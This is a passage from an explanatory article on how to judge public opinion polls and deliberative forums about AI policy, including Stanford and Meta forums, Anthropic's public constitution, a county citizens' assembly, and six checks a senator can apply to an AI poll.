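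The same thing happened with AI agents, systems that can carry out tasks for people. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports on 503 people in the United States and India who discussed them in November 2025. Participants were cautious about letting agents handle medical or financial matters but more open to it with safeguards, such as requiring the user to approve the final step. The lab's *AI Wearables* covers another forum with Meta, on wearable AI devices, with 550 people from the same two countries.

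The Stanford event closest to a legislator's needs concerned an existing law, Colorado's Consumer AI Act, which covers algorithms that make decisions about people in areas like hiring, housing and healthcare. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 deliberative poll with 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado, and control groups of 273 and 67. These groups are small enough that, if true support for a provision were 50 percent in each, chance alone could easily produce a gap of 9 points between the national participants and their control group, and of 18 points in Colorado.

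Selection is a difficulty as well as size, because people who agree to spend a weekend talking about chatbots are unusual. YouGov interviewed 16,344 people for Meta's 2023 forum, and about 9% of them took part. Chang and colleagues weighted the results by characteristics such as age and education and say that they apply to each country's general population. But weighting can't correct for an interest in the subject, and in Germany the participants' views differed from the control group's on 13 of the 36 proposals before the discussions began.

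### A constitution for a chatbot

Anthropic, an AI company, tried a cheaper method in which participants never met. It trains its Claude models partly on a constitution, a list of principles that its employees had written. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to write another with the public. According to Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, about 1,000 Americans proposed rules on an online platform called Polis and voted on each other's. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 34 each.

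The organisers kept statements that won enough support in both opinion groups that Polis identified. About half of the ideas in the resulting constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own. The public version put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Anthropic trained one small model on each constitution, and the one trained on the public version showed less social bias on a standard test and did equally well on language and maths.

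Anthropic's list of the judgement calls behind its public constitution is informative about nonattitudes. In pilots, many people were confused and submitted statements that had nothing to do with AI. The organisers therefore admitted only people who said they had recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and had read news about it. This must have improved the statements, but it also excluded the people whose answers are least settled, much as a poll tilts towards confident people when some groups answer "don't know" more often than others. The resulting constitution therefore does not fully represent the public.

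The consensus rule also removed the hardest questions. It excluded a statement that AI should put the common good above individual rights, and another that it should do the reverse, because the two groups disagreed on both. This is a reasonable way to find common ground, but a model trained on the result has no public guidance on the questions where people most need someone to decide. Participants also voted without discussion, so the exercise is closer to a large poll with an open agenda than to one of Fishkin's deliberative weekends.

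### Who sets the agenda and who acts on the result

Whoever writes the briefing can influence what people conclude from it. Stanford's organisers try to prevent this by having outsiders check the materials. For the forum on agents, these included the Collective Intelligence Project and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil liberties group. Reviewers can make sure that the arguments on each proposal are balanced, but it is harder for them to notice that a proposal is missing. Meta's 2023 forum asked whether chatbots should be humanlike, edgy or romantic, which are questions about how to design a product that Meta intended to offer anyway. The AI companies that sponsored the forum on agents likewise asked how people wanted to use agents. An advocate of slowing down AI would have first asked whether to slow the development of agents.

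The sponsors have no obligation to follow the results either. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) calls them "considered feedback" and does not commit the company to any particular change. An observer of a Fishkin event wrote in Democracy Journal that participants don't vote at the end because "no political authority is waiting for their judgment". This may also affect the quality of the discussion, since people have less reason to think hard when no decision depends on it.

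Snohomish County in Washington State invited 40 randomly selected residents to spend three weekends considering how the county should use AI. They approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*. Forty people are too few to estimate public opinion in the county, but the county government can choose to carry out the recommendations because they concern its own use of AI.

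In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore similarly proposes a citizens' assembly for the whole world. It would reflect humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments. Independence would protect its agenda from the problem that affects Meta's forums, but the assembly would have to persuade a government or a company to carry out its decisions. The county's residents, by contrast, have a government ready to listen but no say over how fast anyone develops AI.

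### Six checks on an AI poll

Few senators can wait for a citizens' assembly, but they can check a few things about an ordinary poll, such as whether it tracks opinion over time and uses validated measures. Dreksler and colleagues drew on a database of about 1,800 survey questions on attitudes to AI and found that the field lacked good tracking studies and used validated measures too little. Most polls will therefore fail at least one of these checks.

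The first is who paid for the poll and who chose its questions. TechNet's either-or question on preemption left out the compromise that many people wanted. Even a sponsor with no stake in AI can select questions in a way that affects the headline result. The Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026) reports that majorities of both parties nationally agreed on 106 policies, including several on AI. The researchers had picked those policies because earlier surveys found support for them in both parties. The agreement on each policy may be real, but the total can't show how often Americans agree.

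A senator should also look for a second poll with different wording. Two polls with nearly the same question about blocking state AI laws got very different results, so neither is safe to quote alone. But a majority favoured federal oversight in all eight of the AI Policy Institute's questions about it, so she can rely on there being a majority, though not on its size.

Next, she should check whether the question mentions what people would have to give up. Diffusion's *UK AI Compass Report*, a survey of 2,774 British adults, asked people to choose between safety and economic opportunity on six issues, including copyright and access to health records. More chose safety on all six, by between three to one and seven to one on the four with the clearest results. These answers are better evidence than answers to a question about whether people want AI to be safe. A question that also says how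 much people would have to give up is a harder test still.

The fourth check is whether the poll let people answer "don't know". Far more people say they have no opinion when a poll offers that option, as the 1978 experiment on liberal and conservative labels showed. If the poll did offer it, the senator should look at who chose it, because they are often older or have less schooling, and she represents them too.

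Answers to a single question are less reliable than answers to a group of related questions. The nine-statement German scale showed how much measurement error one answer about AI can contain. That error matters most for claims that one kind of voter differs from another or that fear of AI predicts support for a law, and less for overall percentages.

The last check is whether anyone has asked the same people again. The political messages that Battiston and colleagues tested had lost their effects two months later, so a poll taken just after a frightening news story may not describe opinion when Congress votes. Repeat interviews are still rare, and according to the Russell Sage Foundation's summary of Magistro's project, no existing dataset follows Americans' beliefs about AI and work over time. A senator who only wants to know how far she can go without a backlash can use a new sample for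 each poll, because she needs to know the general direction of public opinion, not any one person's. If she wants to claim a mandate for a bill, she needs a pollster to interview the same people again before the vote.
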